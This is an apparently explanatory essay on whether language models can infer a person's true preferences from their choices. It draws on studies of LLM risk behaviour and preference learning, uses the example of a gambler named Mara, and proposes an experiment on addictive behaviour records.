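*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 Americans. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a chooser that always maximizes expected payoff. No leading model had a correlation above 0.42 with people, and the closest was Claude Haiku 4.5, which isn't in the reasoning group. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers picked to bring out people's departures from expected value, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary choices. The models chose more like people when they saw a list of past payoffs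 instead of stated odds. Mara's situation is closer to the list of payoffs, since she sees wins and losses.

Asking a model to imagine Mara's state of mind may not fix the problem. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) prompted a small model, Qwen3-4B, to feel various emotions. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled. Anger made it gamble more, even when the sure amount was worth more than the gamble. These emotions shift people's choices in the same directions, but much less. A model told to imagine a craving might exaggerate its effect in the same way.

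Even when models make the same choices as people, they may have different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, choose between standard and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to pick the premium product when the purchase was described as a treat as when it was described as practical. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory the researchers were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes. An AI could likewise predict correctly that Mara will gamble and still be wrong about why she does.

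The evidence that models are too rational is mixed. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied models of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation and found that larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human answers to questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus answered four of six preference questions as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so on one. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), GPT-4o and o1-mini predicted that people would be more cautious with lotteries than they actually were.

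A learner also needs to allow for how much people differ. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) compared nine language models with four leading models specialized for decisions, using survey questions about consumer spending. The language models matched the typical answer about as well, but all nine were worse at matching the spread of answers. This matters for gambling because the typical gambler has no serious problem, and the learner has to recognize the few who do.

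### Recovering one person's preferences

In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) simulated customers with known preferences who divided a budget between two investments. Each customer had some degree of risk aversion and disappointment aversion, which means giving extra weight to the worse outcome. The researchers gave GPT-5, Gemini and Claude up to 125 of a customer's past choices, then asked for recommendations on 25 new problems.

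GPT learned risk aversion fairly well but mostly failed to learn disappointment aversion. After 125 choices by a customer with a slight aversion to disappointment, its recommendations still implied no such aversion, which is what the standard theory of rational choice assumes. Claude and three ordinary machine-learning methods learned both, so the information was in the data. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT might similarly learn a person's patience but not their present bias, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, a learner built on such a model would keep interpreting Mara's evenings as the choices of a consistent person, however many evenings it observed.

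The customers in this study never made mistakes by their own standards, so a model only had to learn an unusual preference. With Mara, it would also have to decide which of her choices to trust. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared predictions from people's written instructions with predictions from their past choices. When the two disagreed, Claude Opus 4.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the instructions. The paper suggests that this is because Anthropic's training emphasizes a user's stated goals while OpenAI's relies on people's ratings. If Mara writes that she wants to stop gambling and then gambles on 20 evenings, what a model concludes she wants may depend on which company made it.

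Models can also overlook the most informative event in a record. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tested whether models could infer people's preferences from demonstrations of everyday tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly identified about 63% of preferences between options and 52% of preferences about the order of steps. After seeing someone wash fruit before cutting it, the model often left out the brief washing step. A model could likewise overlook Mara's sign-up for self-exclusion, which takes a few minutes and happens only once.

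### What Mara's savings say about her gambling

A language model can also use what Mara says about the rest of her life. de Font-Reaulx argues that a learner should infer people's values from their other values as well as from their behavior. People do this all the time. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because the cousin presumably values his health.

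His proposal splits the value of anything into two parts:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of o's impacts on everything else the person values

Here r(o) is the value o has for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is how much the person wants x, multiplied by how much she believes o changes the chance of x.

Suppose Mara says that she is saving for her children's education, and the learner estimates that having the money is worth 300 units to her. Suppose also that the learner takes her 20 evenings at face value and infers, as before, that an evening of gambling has a total value of +1. What gambling is worth for its own sake then depends on what she believes it does to her savings:

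| What Mara believes an evening of gambling does to her chance of having the money | Impact | Value of gambling for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers it by 1 percentage point | −3 | +4 |
| Makes no difference | 0 | +1 |
| Raises it by 1 percentage point | +3 | −2 |

In the last row, Mara would rather not gamble, but she does because she thinks she will win the money for her children. What looked like a taste for excitement would then be a mistaken attempt to look after her family. The best help would be to tell her the odds. De Font-Reaulx raises a similar question about someone who smokes only because he thinks it's harmless, and doesn't settle whether an AI should help him smoke.

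The first row shows the danger of assuming that Mara never errs. The more she cares about her children, the more the learner has to conclude that she loves gambling, since she gambles in spite of them. To avoid this, the learner needs a separate estimate of what gambling is worth to her for its own sake. If she privately rates gambling itself at +2, and she knows what it does to her savings, the total is −1. Her gambling on 20 evenings would then be evidence of a mistake.

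Her savings also help the learner predict choices she has never faced. If she wants the money for her children's education, she would presumably welcome a scholarship for them, even though it wouldn't give her an evening's excitement. The method doesn't rule out the hedonist's reply that she wants her children educated only because it would please her.

de Font-Reaulx's proposal is an argument, and he hasn't tested it on people. It assumes that a person's values fit together through reasoning about means and ends, and a craving may not fit with anything else she wants. It also relies on Mara describing her values correctly. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people thought that urgency determined when they wanted help with an email, but their choices depended more on how much effort the email took. The learner could check Mara's words against what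 she does on payday. If she moves money into savings before she opens the gambling site, she probably means what she says.

A learner that states its inferences in words also lets the person correct them. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a model proposed descriptions of a participant's preferences, and the participant confirmed or removed each one. Mara could remove "gambles because she enjoys it" and keep "wants to pay for her children's education".

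### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No study seems to have given a language model a record of someone's addictive behavior and asked what that person wants. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) instead examines whether models themselves gamble compulsively.

The experiment would need several hundred people who gamble about as often as Mara and agree to share their betting records, including some who are content with their gambling. The researchers would also collect each person's private notes about money and family, records of any self-exclusion, and answers to a morning question about blocking the site. Over the following year, they would ask participants several times, at calm moments and in different words, whether they would rather have gambled less. These answers wouldn't prove what anyone truly wants, for the reasons given in the section on reflective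 endorsement, but they would be a better standard than the bets.

The models would first see only the bets. Contented and regretful gamblers can have the same betting record, so the answers would reveal what each model assumes about gamblers. If 60 out of 100 people with a given record wish they had gambled less, a well-informed model should give a probability of about 60% that any one of them does. An answer of 5% would mean that the model treats compulsive use as preference, as the laboratory results suggest it might, and an answer of 99% would mean that it treats nearly every frequent gambler as an addict. The researchers would then add the other evidence one piece at a time and check whether the models' probabilities move toward what people later say.

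They should also try changing only the activity, for example from gambling to online chess. Some change in the answers would be reasonable, because regret is probably more common among gamblers. But if the model calls the gambling a mistake and the chess a passion when both records contain the same written regrets, it is judging the activity instead of the person.

Part of the experiment should simulate gamblers, as Kim and colleagues simulated investors. One gambler could have a present bias and another could simply like gambling. Both would gamble the same way in the evening but give different answers the next morning. The researchers would know which was which, so they could check whether the model told them apart. They should test both reasoning and conversational models, since Ge and colleagues found that the two kinds make very different choices.

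In a last test, about pleasure, the researchers could offer the real participants the earlier choice between a machine that pays money and one that pays tokens, and have the models predict their answers from the records. If a model expects people to accept the tokens but most choose the money, it has wrongly inferred that they play only for fun.
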